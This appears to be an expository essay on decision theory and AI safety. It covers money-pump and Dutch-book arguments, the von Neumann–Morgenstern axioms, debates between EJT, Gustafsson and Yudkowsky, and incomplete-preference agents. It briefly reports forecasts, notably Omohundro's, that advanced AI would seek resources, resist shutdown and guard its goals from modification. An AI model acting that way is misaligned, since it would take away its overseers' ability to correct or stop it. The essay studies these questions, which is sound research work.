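# Whether Coherence Requirements Can Rule Out AI Agent Designs in Advance

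## What it means to rule out an agent design

A coherence requirement is a condition on how an agent's own preferences, beliefs, plans or descriptions of itself fit together. It doesn't limit what the agent wants. A machine that wants to collect stamps and one that wants to cure malaria can both satisfy the requirement, and either can fail it, for example by ranking plan A above plan B, B above C, and C above A. Since the late 2000s, researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, have used such requirements to reason about systems that nobody has built. They make exclusion arguments, which have roughly this form: advanced agents will be coherent, certain designs are not coherent, and so nobody should expect advanced agents to have those designs.

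One reason to want such arguments is to forecast how future AI systems will behave. Nobody can study a machine that does not exist, but if a property follows from being good at getting what one wants, any machine that is good at this should have it, whoever builds it. *There are no coherence theorems* (EJT), an essay critical of the whole approach, describes the usual forecast, which is that coherent agents will look goal-directed, tend to acquire power and resources, and resist people who try to shut them down or change their goals. The other reason is to save effort in safety research. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that it is not enough for an AI system to start out with a safety property if the system then has a motive to remove it, whether by rewriting itself or by influencing the people around it. A proof that some safety design could not last would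 spare its developers years of work, but a mistaken proof could turn people away from a design that works.

### Agents, preferences and expected utility

Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. This definition is loose enough to include a pocket calculator, although viewing a calculator as an agent doesn't help us understand it. The chapter's working example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing.

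A policy specifies what an agent does in response to everything it might observe. One policy for the cleaner is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. Demski and colleagues treat an agent's memory as part of what it observes, so even an agent with a long history has a single policy.

An agent strictly prefers one option to another if it ranks the first at least as high as the second but not vice versa. It is indifferent between them if it ranks each at least as high as the other. A lottery is an option that can lead to several outcomes with known probabilities. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

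The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam to show how preferences can be turned into utilities. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is the expected utility of the lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam that the traveller likes exactly as much as Bangkok. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The traveller can use this figure in new choices. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff has an expected utility of 0.6, so the traveller should choose Bangkok instead, but should choose the lottery if the chance is 80 per cent. The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4 and the two lotteries are 3.4 and 4.2, so every choice stays the same.

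An expected-utility maximiser is an agent whose choices an observer can represent as always picking the option with the highest expected utility, whether or not the agent actually calculates expected utilities.

### A design is more than its behaviour

An agent design specifies how an agent forms beliefs, ranks options and chooses, as distinct from the behaviour that results. *Intelligent Agents* similarly distinguishes the agent function, an abstract table listing the action for every possible history of percepts, from the agent program, which physically runs. Many programs can implement the same function. One vacuum cleaner might look up each history in a stored table, another might apply a one-line rule for responding to dirt, and a third might score each move by the expected amount of clean floor. If the third breaks ties the right way, all three can behave identically. Only the third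 has anything like a utility function inside it, but observing their behaviour would not reveal which machine was which.

It matters whether a requirement applies to an agent's behaviour or to the machinery behind it. Completeness, for example, requires that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if "prefers" means only "would pick", completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to pick something. A requirement that no agent could fail can't rule out any design. EJT doubts that completeness is automatic even in this sense, since an agent forced to pick may pick arbitrarily. If a preference is instead a judgement that lies behind the pick, completeness is a substantive requirement, but a doubtful one. It is unclear, for instance, whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning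 to read with two more people living to sixty.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea finds a similar split in accounts of what makes an AI system an agent. In *Representation and Agency*, he uses coherence loosely to mean that an agent should not undermine in one action what it was trying to achieve in another, as a guest does who skips the buffet to impress friends and then gorges a minute later. Accounts that infer goals from patterns of behaviour guarantee some coherence, because without it there would be no pattern. Accounts based on real internal representations do not, because a machine may contain several goals and excellent methods for pursuing each, yet have nothing that trades them off consistently. Shea thinks this danger grows as the machinery for pursuing goals becomes more complex, which is a reason to doubt that more capable systems will automatically be coherent.

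### Four senses of "ruled out"

An agent design can be ruled out because its specification contradicts itself. Suppose an engineer asks for an agent that strictly prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and also for a utility function that represents those preferences. The function would have to satisfy u(A) < u(B) < u(C) < u(A), which is impossible because no number is smaller than itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant's survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, contains a less obvious case. An agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment, so it cannot hold an accurate and fully detailed model of it. Contradiction is the strongest sense of "ruled out" because it holds in every environment and under every method of training. It is also narrow, since an engineer who drops the requirement for a utility function can implement the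 cyclic preferences in a few lines of code.

One can show that the cyclic agent pursues dominated strategies. EJT defines a strategy as dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the standard illustration, a creature that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. It will pay a tiny sum for each trade as it swaps an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple, so it ends up with the fruit it began with and less money. Such an agent can exist, and the objection to it is that in some situations it does worse by its own standards than it could have.

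An agent might also replace itself with a different kind of agent. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, given the choice of how to rewrite itself or build a successor, it will only produce an agent that thinks similarly in that regard. An agent that accepts any plan with high enough expected utility is not reflectively stable in this regard. It would approve a successor of its own kind, but it may equally approve one that insists on the best plan available, since that successor's results would also be good enough. Such an agent can be built and can run without wasting anything, but it may not keep its design if it gets the chance to change it.

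Finally, ruling out a design can mean that training or competition is unlikely to produce it. This is an empirical claim, which the mathematics of coherence does not settle. Wentworth's *Selection Theorems*, a proposal for studying which kinds of agent selection favours, acknowledges that coherence theorems do not directly address selection. They show that another strategy dominates, so we expect the dominating strategy to be selected, all else equal. But all else is often not equal, since a design that loses a little on unusual sequences of trades may take less compute to run or be much easier to train.

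A contradictory design is ruled out in every sense, but otherwise ruling out a design in one sense does not necessarily rule it out in another. An agent that cannot rewrite itself can go on paying for the same apple indefinitely. An agent with no dominated strategies may never appear because no training process happens to find it. Forecasters need the claim about training and competition, but the theorems mostly concern what can be represented mathematically.

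Part of the trouble is that writers use "incoherent" and "irrational" for every kind of failure. Another part is that a theorem's certainty makes the claims that follow it seem certain too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent is representable as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and EJT observes that dominated strategies don't appear in their theorem. Getting from the theorem to a warning about losses takes a separate argument, whose assumptions may be false. EJT also points out that philosophers outside AI safety use coherence arguments to show that rationality requires an agent to satisfy the axioms, while people in AI safety use them to support the claim that advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, since people often violate requirements of rationality.

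Demski's essay *Coherent Care* suggests how advice to agents slides into a forecast of their behavior. It distinguishes an advice stance, which asks what an agent in a given position ought to do, a design stance, which asks which decision procedure would be best to build, and a naturalist stance, which tries to describe the agents one finds. Advice against trading in circles is sound, but it becomes a forecast only if someone or something acts on it.

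### The exclusion argument in four steps

An exclusion argument that aims at a forecast has to establish four things, and it pays to check them in this order:

1. The requirement has a precise statement.
2. The design violates it.
3. The violation has a cost.
4. Some process removes agents that bear the cost.

The requirement in the fruit trader example is transitivity, which means that an agent that ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, must rank C at least as high as A. Whether an agent violates this requirement depends on how its options are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who compares the first car with the second on speed, the second with the third on safety, and the third with the first on beauty, and who may end up ranking them in a circle. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see no reason why such a buyer's preferences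 should be transitive. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how the buyer perceives a car, the description of the option should include that change. Describing the options this finely removes both the circle and the violation. The first two steps therefore need to use the same description of the options, fixed before anyone looks for a violation.

The cost is also conditional. The fruit trader loses money only if someone turns up with the right fruit and offers the right series of swaps, which philosophers call a money pump.

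Removal is the step that authors most often leave out. AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the flaw, which could be hard when the flaw is a logical relation among all its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. The prospect of loss must move it towards coherence, rather than towards the conclusion that losing money is fine because each swap was an improvement. And it must be able to alter its own preferences. Its makers could step in, but they would mostly want its preferences to match their own, and it is less clear that coherence gives them a further reason to act. AI Impacts concludes that there is a pressure towards coherence but that, for all anyone knows, it may often be too weak to matter.

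AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it changes how probable different behaviours are. This is a fair defence against critics who treat exclusion as all or nothing. But to use the argument, a forecaster needs to know how large the change is, and no representation theorem provides that.

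The number of steps needed in an argument against an agent design depends on the conclusion. To show that a design is contradictory, it is enough to show that it violates a precisely stated requirement of logic. To show that the agent follows dominated strategies, one must also show that the violation leaves it worse off. An argument that the agent will replace itself needs a loss that the agent can recognise and care about, because the agent itself must remove the design. An argument that training or a market will remove the design needs a loss that affects what the training rewards or what buyers notice.

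### Five requirements

The most familiar requirement is that an agent's preferences be consistent. The fruit trader took losses because it violated this requirement. Such a violation is usually grounds for arguing that an agent pursues dominated strategies.

An agent has stable goals if it would keep them when given access to its own code. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that values only paperclips, which would try to build only other agents that value paperclips. This requirement matters for safety because a goal that developers deliberately give an agent is of little use if the agent would remove it.

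Having stable goals doesn't guarantee a stable decision rule, since an agent could keep its goals and still want a different method of choosing how to pursue them. Demski and colleagues write that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another one, and they regard this as a rather strict test.

An agent has difficulty trusting a successor more intelligent than itself. *Embedded Agency* describes the first agent as having all the power at the outset, because it decides what to build, but the successor has the advantage once it is built. The first agent cannot check each of the successor's future decisions in advance, so it needs a more general reason to trust the successor, and results in mathematical logic limit what it can prove about a reasoner as strong as itself.

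Coherent self-prediction concerns agents that model a world that includes them. Such an agent may learn what it will do, and *Embedded Agency* shows that this knowledge can break an ordinary method of choosing actions. To evaluate an action by conditional probability, the agent divides by the probability that it will take that action. If it already knows it won't take the action, that probability is zero and the result is undefined.

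## Testing preferences: what money pumps and utility theorems show

To test a design's preferences, an analyst fixes a list of options, records how the agent would rank each pair, and checks the rankings against a set of axioms. If the rankings violate an axiom, the analyst looks for a series of trades or bets that the agent would accept and that would leave it worse off by its own standards. An argument for ruling out the design uses the axioms to state exactly what the agent's preferences must satisfy, and the trades are meant to show that violating an axiom harms the agent.

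### The four axioms

The usual axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for preferences over lotteries, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT) sets out in full. Under Completeness, the agent can compare any two options, and under Transitivity, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other two axioms concern mixtures of lotteries. The notation pX + (1−p)Z means a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

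- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it strictly prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z, for every Z and every p between 0 and 1 (not counting 0 and 1 themselves).
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some lottery over X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery over X and Z. Both lotteries must leave some chance of each outcome.

Independence means that a possibility common to both options should not affect which one someone prefers. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home. The traveller who ranked Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam satisfied Continuity, since an 80 per cent chance of Cardiff was better than Bangkok and a 60 per cent chance was worse. A traveller who refused to swap Bangkok for any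 lottery that included a chance of Amsterdam, however small, would violate Continuity.

An agent that violates any one of the four axioms cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. Showing that the agent loses anything as a result requires a further argument.

### A cycle that costs pennies

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by Yudkowsky, makes that argument with a pizza version of the fruit trader. A customer prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a slice of mushroom, the customer pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. The customer now has the original slice and one penny less. If the dealer charges a penny for every swap, a customer who starts with 100 pennies has 97 after one round and one after 33.

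Gustafsson (2022) defends the axioms as requirements of rationality in *Money-Pump Arguments*, but concedes that the standard pump isn't very convincing because the customer never looks ahead. Suppose the customer knows that the dealer will offer pineapple for mushroom, then onion for pineapple, then mushroom for onion, with a penny due on the last swap. The customer can reason backwards from the last offer, which they would accept because they prefer mushroom less a penny to onion. Accepting onion at the second offer therefore means ending up with mushroom and paying for it. The customer prefers pineapple to that, so they take the pineapple, refuse the second swap and pay nothing.

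Gustafsson's remedy is to ask for the money first. The customer again holds mushroom, and the dealer announces three offers:

1. Pay a penny to keep the mushroom slice and end the dealing.
2. Failing that, swap mushroom for onion and end the dealing.
3. Failing that, swap mushroom for pineapple.

At the third offer the customer would take pineapple, so the second offer is a choice between onion and pineapple, and the customer would take onion. The first offer is therefore a choice between onion and mushroom less a penny, and the customer pays the penny. Refusing all three offers would have left the customer with the same slice for free. Here, looking ahead is what leads the customer to pay. Gustafsson also shows how to lengthen the sequence until the customer pays more than a million dollars, provided that the customer's preferences stay the same when every option comes with a little more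 money.

The customer could still escape by caring how a slice was obtained and ranking "mushroom I paid for when I could have had it free" below onion. Gustafsson answers that if outcomes could be distinguished this freely, no sequence of choices would count as irrational, and holds that two outcomes differ only if a rational agent is allowed to care about the difference. This answer may satisfy a philosopher, but it is less useful for forecasting, because an engineer can build a machine that cares about the difference whether or not caring is rational. EJT makes a similar point about an agent that pays to go from vanilla to strawberry to chocolate and back to vanilla. The agent has a reason to change if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades.

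### A Dutch book

A similar test works for beliefs. Suppose an agent has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. The agent regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for another that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1. The agent is safe from both schemes only if its two credences add to 1.

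Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and Gustafsson describes Dutch-book arguments as money-pump arguments about credences. These arguments assume that the agent will buy or sell any number of tickets at a price equal to its credence. Yudkowsky admits that this would be unwise in real life, because the person on the other side of the bet may know more. In his alternative, an agent that gives heads a 60 per cent chance and tails a 70 per cent chance would trade one apple for 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, because it values that offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. This version doesn't need a bookmaker, but it assumes that the agent already weighs outcomes by multiplying each one's value by its probability and adding the results.

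### How the tests became a forecast

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro used arguments of this kind to predict what advanced AI would be like. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), Omohundro argued that self-improvement would turn all the kinds of AI system then in use, including neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem-provers, into rational economic agents. A self-improving system would try to eliminate vulnerabilities that left it open to loss or destruction. Omohundro's paper *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) adds that such systems would have four drives, towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) predicts that almost all of them would also protect their utility functions from modification, and opens with a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off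 unless its makers designed it very carefully.

Unlike many later versions, this argument includes a mechanism that would remove incoherent designs, namely that they would rewrite themselves. Its weak point is the claim that every design without a utility function is vulnerable. According to EJT, the 2007 paper overlooks Completeness and Continuity, and confuses preferences that have no cycles with transitive preferences. For choices involving known probabilities, the paper relies on an earlier argument by the economist Jerry Green, who assumed every axiom except Independence.

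*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of the 2008 paper, objects instead to the claim about self-rewriting. It argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser, partly because real agents can only be approximately rational. But the critique also wrongly says the theorem shows that all agents other than expected-utility maximisers are exploitable.

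Yudkowsky's essay tries to derive all of expected utility from the idea of not wasting what one wants. After the pizza example, it turns to Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives the hospital saves. Suppose Robert pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. No single price per life fits both decisions, because paying for the transplant implies that a life is worth at least $1 million, and refusing the machine implies that it is worth at most about $33,000. Buying the machine instead would save two more lives and leave $900,000 over. Yudkowsky concludes that an administrator who wastes no chance to save lives must behave as if lives had a consistent price, with some allowance for options too large for the budget. But because Robert cares only about the number of lives saved, he can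 already rank every pair of outcomes, so the example assumes Completeness.

The essay adapts its Independence example from the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in people's choices between gambles. Most people prefer a certain million dollars to a 90 per cent chance of five million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of five million to a 50 per cent chance of one million. If the utility of getting nothing is set at 0, the first preference requires u(1 million) > 0.9 × u(5 million), and the second requires 0.5 × u(1 million) < 0.45 × u(5 million). Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives the reverse of the first, so no utility function fits both preferences.

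The second pair of gambles is just a 50 per cent chance of facing the first pair, which makes a pump possible. A switch starts at A, and a coin toss will decide whether the player gets to play. Before the toss, the player prefers 2B, so pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin allows play, the player then prefers 1A and pays another penny to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved one or two pennies, depending on the coin. But a player who foresees this can decline to pay the first penny, and a player who moves the switch to B and leaves it there hasn't followed a dominated strategy either. So this simple version only works on players who neither look ahead nor stick to their plans.

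Yudkowsky concludes from these examples that not being viewable as an expected-utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". He is more modest in a footnote, where he describes the examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, since none of them is a proof. He points to the complete class theorem, proved by the statistician Abraham Wald, for the real argument, but admits he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration.

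### What the cited theorems establish

EJT went through the theorems that writers had cited for this claim and compared what each one assumes with what it concludes.

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it concludes | Does it mention dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries with known probabilities satisfy the four axioms | The agent is representable as an expected-utility maximiser | No |
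| Savage | Preferences satisfy a different set of axioms, with no probabilities given | The agent is representable as an expected-utility maximiser, with probabilities derived from its preferences | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions satisfy another set of axioms | The agent is representable as an expected-utility maximiser | No |
| Dutch book | The agent bets according to its credences | It can face a guaranteed loss if and only if its credences break the laws of probability (a related result covers how it updates them) | Yes, but it constrains only credences |
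| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms | Those degrees of belief behave like probabilities | No |
| Complete class | The agent's preferences over results are already complete and transitive | Its policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Yes |

The complete class theorem comes closest to what the forecast needs. For example, suppose that carrying an umbrella scores 8 if it rains and 5 if it stays dry, leaving it at home scores 2 and 10, and wearing a hat instead scores 4 and 6. Neither carrying the umbrella nor leaving it at home dominates the hat, because each does worse than the hat in one kind of weather. But tossing a coin between them scores 5 on average in rain and 7.5 when dry, which beats the hat in both. The hat is also never the best choice in expectation, because carrying the umbrella is better when the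 chance of rain is above 5/11, leaving it at home is better when the chance is below that, and both are better at exactly 5/11. The undominated policies are the ones that are best in expectation for some probability of rain.

The complete class theorem derives probabilities from scores it takes as given. An agent with no settled view on whether getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella would have no scores to put in the table, so the theorem cannot show that an agent must have complete preferences.

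### Preferences without cycles can still be intransitive

The penny pump shows only that strict preferences must not form a cycle, which is a weaker requirement than transitivity. Gustafsson illustrates the difference with a coffee drinker who cares only about taste, and who can tell three lumps of sugar from one but can't tell either from two. The drinker prefers three lumps to one, but is indifferent between one and two, and between two and three. These strict preferences don't form a cycle, and the drinker has no reason to pay to move from one lump to two or from two to three. The ranking is still intransitive, because the drinker ranks one lump at least as high as two, and two at least as high as three, but doesn't rank one at least as high as three.

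*Money-Pump Arguments* shows how small charges can turn such a ranking into a cycle. Suppose the drinker would pay more than two cents for the better taste of three lumps over one. The drinker then prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump for nothing. The drinker also prefers one lump for nothing to two lumps for one cent, since they taste the same and the first is cheaper, and for the same reason prefers two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the upfront pump works on them.

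The argument assumes that a one-cent charge is always enough to break a tie. Gustafsson grants that this assumption is a special case of transitivity, so the argument partly assumes what it is meant to prove. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and one to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson would treat this indifference as a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that persists when one option gets slightly better or worse. Gustafsson has a separate argument against such gaps.

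The book also gives a proof that doesn't involve charges. The drinker compares three gambles on three equally likely events. The first gives three, one and two lumps in the respective events, the second gives one, two and three, and the third gives two, three and one. To the drinker, the first gamble is better than the second in one event and just as good in the other two. The same is true of the second compared with the third, and the third compared with the first. If the drinker always prefers a gamble that is better in some event and worse in none, their preferences over these gambles form a cycle.

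### Do coherence theorems exist?

EJT concludes that no theorem supports the usual argument. The argument needs a theorem showing that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and none of the six shows this. Four of them don't mention dominated strategies, the Dutch book result doesn't concern preferences, and the complete class theorem assumes part of what the argument has to prove. EJT's objection holds even if someone is trying to exploit the agent, because the missing theorem would only have to show that the agent does worse than it could in at least one situation.

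Yudkowsky replied in the comments by offering to complete the missing theorem. He argued that transitivity is required because an agent with cyclic preferences can be charged a penny per trade. His argument for completeness was that if an agent cannot compare two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle, and the agent presumably won't object because it has no preference either way. Combining these arguments with the complete class theorem, he said, gives a coherence theorem.

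The problem with the first part of Yudkowsky's proposal is that the penny pump rules out cycles but not every failure of transitivity, as the coffee drinker shows. Gustafsson's small charges mostly fix this, but they require an extra assumption about ties. The second part has a more serious problem. An agent with no preference between two goods may still refuse to swap them, and it has good reason to refuse if it remembers turning down something better than what it is now being offered. The proposal is therefore a reasonable argument, but calling it a theorem hides its dependence on how agents behave when they have no preference.

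Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent yet not dominated. He suggested that EJT's objection might only amount to pointing at a rock, which can't be exploited because it wants nothing. The reply was that a rock can count as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. The request for an example is still fair, because forecasters want to know about capable AI systems, and a proof that some undominated agents lack utility functions doesn't show that capable systems will be among them.

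Other commenters thought the dispute was about a word. They found it misleading to say that there are no coherence theorems, since the theorems exist and bear on coherence. One compared it to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Another gave a small theorem of the disputed kind. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip ever costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, then it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first, because otherwise the round trip would be a money pump.

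This theorem derives a consistency condition from the absence of exploitation, so the commenters are right that the essay's title is too strong. But it proves much less than expected utility maximization, and it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every pair of worlds. If "coherence theorem" covers any result linking consistency to some penalty, such theorems exist, but they don't show that advanced agents will have utility functions. The important disagreement is about whether capable agents must have complete preferences.

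### Money pumps for every axiom

Gustafsson's book is the most thorough attempt to defend the axioms by money pumps alone. Its argument for Completeness doesn't rely on the other three axioms. The argument for Transitivity relies on Completeness, and the argument for Independence relies on both. The book offers only an almost-money-pump argument for Continuity, which relies on all the other axioms. If the argument for Completeness fails, the rest lose their support, except for the case against cycles of strict preference, which doesn't use Completeness.

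The arguments also share an assumption that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has already turned down. An agent that sticks to a plan violates this assumption, and Gustafsson argues at length that sticking to plans is not a good response to the arguments. Even if he is right about what is rational, EJT points out that a forecast needs a different premise, namely that advanced agents will in fact ignore the options they have passed up. A machine with a memory could easily be built to take those options into account, so the forecast needs evidence that it won't be.

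### Which designs the test excludes

The test is strongest against agents whose strict preferences form a cycle. Such an agent pursues a dominated strategy when it faces the upfront pump, even if it knows every offer in advance. This assumes that it would pay some small amount for each thing it prefers, that it cares about what it pays, that its preferences are over the goods themselves rather than the history of trades, and that it considers only the options still open to it when it chooses. The test also rules out agents like the coffee drinker if any small charge is enough to break a tie.

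Coherence requirements rule out an agent whose credences in a claim and its negation don't add up to 1 if the agent will buy and sell bets at those credences. But a system that reports such credences when asked, and doesn't use them to set prices or make decisions, may lose nothing.

The case against agents that violate Independence is weaker. It assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive, and that they won't commit to a plan and stick to it. Money pumps give little reason to rule out a design that violates only Continuity, since even Gustafsson has no full money pump against it.

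AI Impacts notes that coherence arguments apply only to creatures whose choices might thwart their own preferences, and some possible systems may have no such preferences. These arguments also do not rule out agents that have preferences but cannot compare every pair of options, unless an agent with no preference between two things can be made to accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

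## Whether agents with incomplete preferences are excluded

An agent that violates Completeness has at least one preferential gap, like the traveller who still had no preference between Austin and Boston when the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gaps are the hardest case for the preference test because they don't look like mistakes. The agent's preferences need not form a cycle, and they may be consistent with one another. One proposal for AI systems that let people switch them off relies on preferential gaps.

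### Telling a gap from indifference

EJT explains the difference with two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. Most people have no preference between the pots. If an eleventh bill is added to one, anyone who likes money will prefer that pot. Because one extra bill is enough to create a preference, the original lack of preference was indifference.

Someone may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that, as it may not, they have a gap between the two. If the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg plus a dollar would have more, and the person would have to prefer it to the album. If their utilities differed, the person would have had a preference from the start. A large enough sum might still create a preference, but EJT notes that there doesn't have to be a sum that would.

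### A pump that the agent can refuse

Call the egg A, the same egg with a small scratch A−, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of the eggs. EJT takes the following money pump from the philosopher Ruth Chang, and the agent knows the whole of it in advance:

- At node 1, the agent can take A and stop, or go on to node 2.
- At node 2, it can take B or A−.

At node 1 the agent has no preference between A and B, so it may go on. At node 2 it has no preference between B and A−, so it may take either. If it goes on and then takes A−, it has followed a dominated strategy, because it ends up with a scratched egg when it could have had a perfect one.

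But the agent's preferences didn't require it to do this. It could have taken A at node 1 or B at node 2 without giving up anything it preferred. Chang's pump therefore shows only that an agent with a gap is permitted to lose, whereas in the upfront pump against cyclic preferences, the customer's preferences required every step.

An agent that settled each of these choices by tossing a fair coin would still end up with the scratched egg a quarter of the time, which its designers would want to prevent. EJT proposes a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has refused A can't then take A−, so it takes B. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it didn't prefer A− to B.

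### Why the policy never requires a sacrifice

The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes made the agent choose an option it liked less than another available option. EJT argues that this can't happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last choice to the first.

Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It foresaw this choice and would have kept A if both options were worse, so at least one of them is no worse than A. Suppose the policy forbids B because B is worse than A. The agent must then take C, which would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, contradicting the fact that at least one option is no worse than A. The policy therefore only decides between options where the agent had no preference.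 EJT says the proof extends easily to longer sequences.

Each assumption matters to the argument. Without foreknowledge of its later options, the agent can turn down A in the hope of something better and then find only worse options. This can also happen to an agent with complete preferences, so EJT attributes it to the agent's ignorance rather than the gap in its preferences. In a later comment, however, EJT was less sure that foreknowledge is a reasonable assumption when forecasting what advanced AI will do.

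Without transitivity, the agent can behave oddly even when it avoids dominated strategies. One commenter imagined an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. It can take A, or take C and then have the chance to upgrade to B for a penny and to A for another penny. The agent foresees that if it took C, it would end up with A after paying two pennies, so it will pay one penny to take A at the start. It might have taken C if the upgrades weren't available, so it is paying to avoid having more options. EJT was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent never settles for something it likes less than an available alternative.

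The policy also had to be narrowed. Suppose an agent turns down one lottery ticket for a better one, and the better ticket loses. Someone then offers the agent a slightly worse version of the ticket it turned down. The original policy forbids this trade, even though a ticket with some chance of winning is better than a losing one. EJT accepted the point and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since it refused the earlier option.

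Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences compel it to lose. It relies on a rule of precaution: an agent that can have A should not go on to a choice between B and A−. Under Decision-Tree Separability, having refused A is irrelevant at node 2, so taking A− there isn't a mistake, and the mistake must have been refusing A at node 1. An agent that follows EJT's policy doesn't need this precaution because it knows it won't take A−. Another commenter thought the precaution looked wrong in any case. Applied generally, it would make someone who can't compare apples with bananas prefer a banana to an apple that came with a tiny risk of getting a slightly worse banana instead. The tiny risk could justify that preference if the person found the two fruits equally good, but not if they can't compare them.

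### Petersen's theorems

EJT's policy only rules out choosing something worse than an option the agent refused earlier, so it doesn't prevent every kind of loss. Suppose an agent holding the egg can swap it for the album, and then swap the album for an egg and a dollar. If it keeps the original egg, it follows the policy but misses out on a guaranteed dollar.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) addresses both problems with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent rules out any complete plan still open to it that is worse than another open plan. Of the plans that remain, it also rules out any that was worse than another remaining plan at an earlier step. It can then pick any plan that is left. The rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, because the comparison with earlier steps only narrows down plans that were already acceptable.

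Petersen distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also avoids sure losses and takes sure gains whenever its preferences allow. When nothing is uncertain, even agents that don't look ahead are unexploitable if their preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

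Opportunism is harder to guarantee. Petersen proves that the rule guarantees it for agents that make a new plan at every step, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For agents that reason backwards, the proof works without that restriction. These agents need the rule's backward look, since Petersen also proves that they can miss out without it. Agents that commit to a plan at the start and stick to it get the same protection almost by definition.

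These results counter the claim that every agent with incomplete preferences is liable to pursue dominated strategies. But they apply only to agents that follow a particular rule, and they don't show that training would produce such an agent. The rule is also demanding, because the agent has to remember what it turned down and compare whole plans.

### The case for filling the gaps

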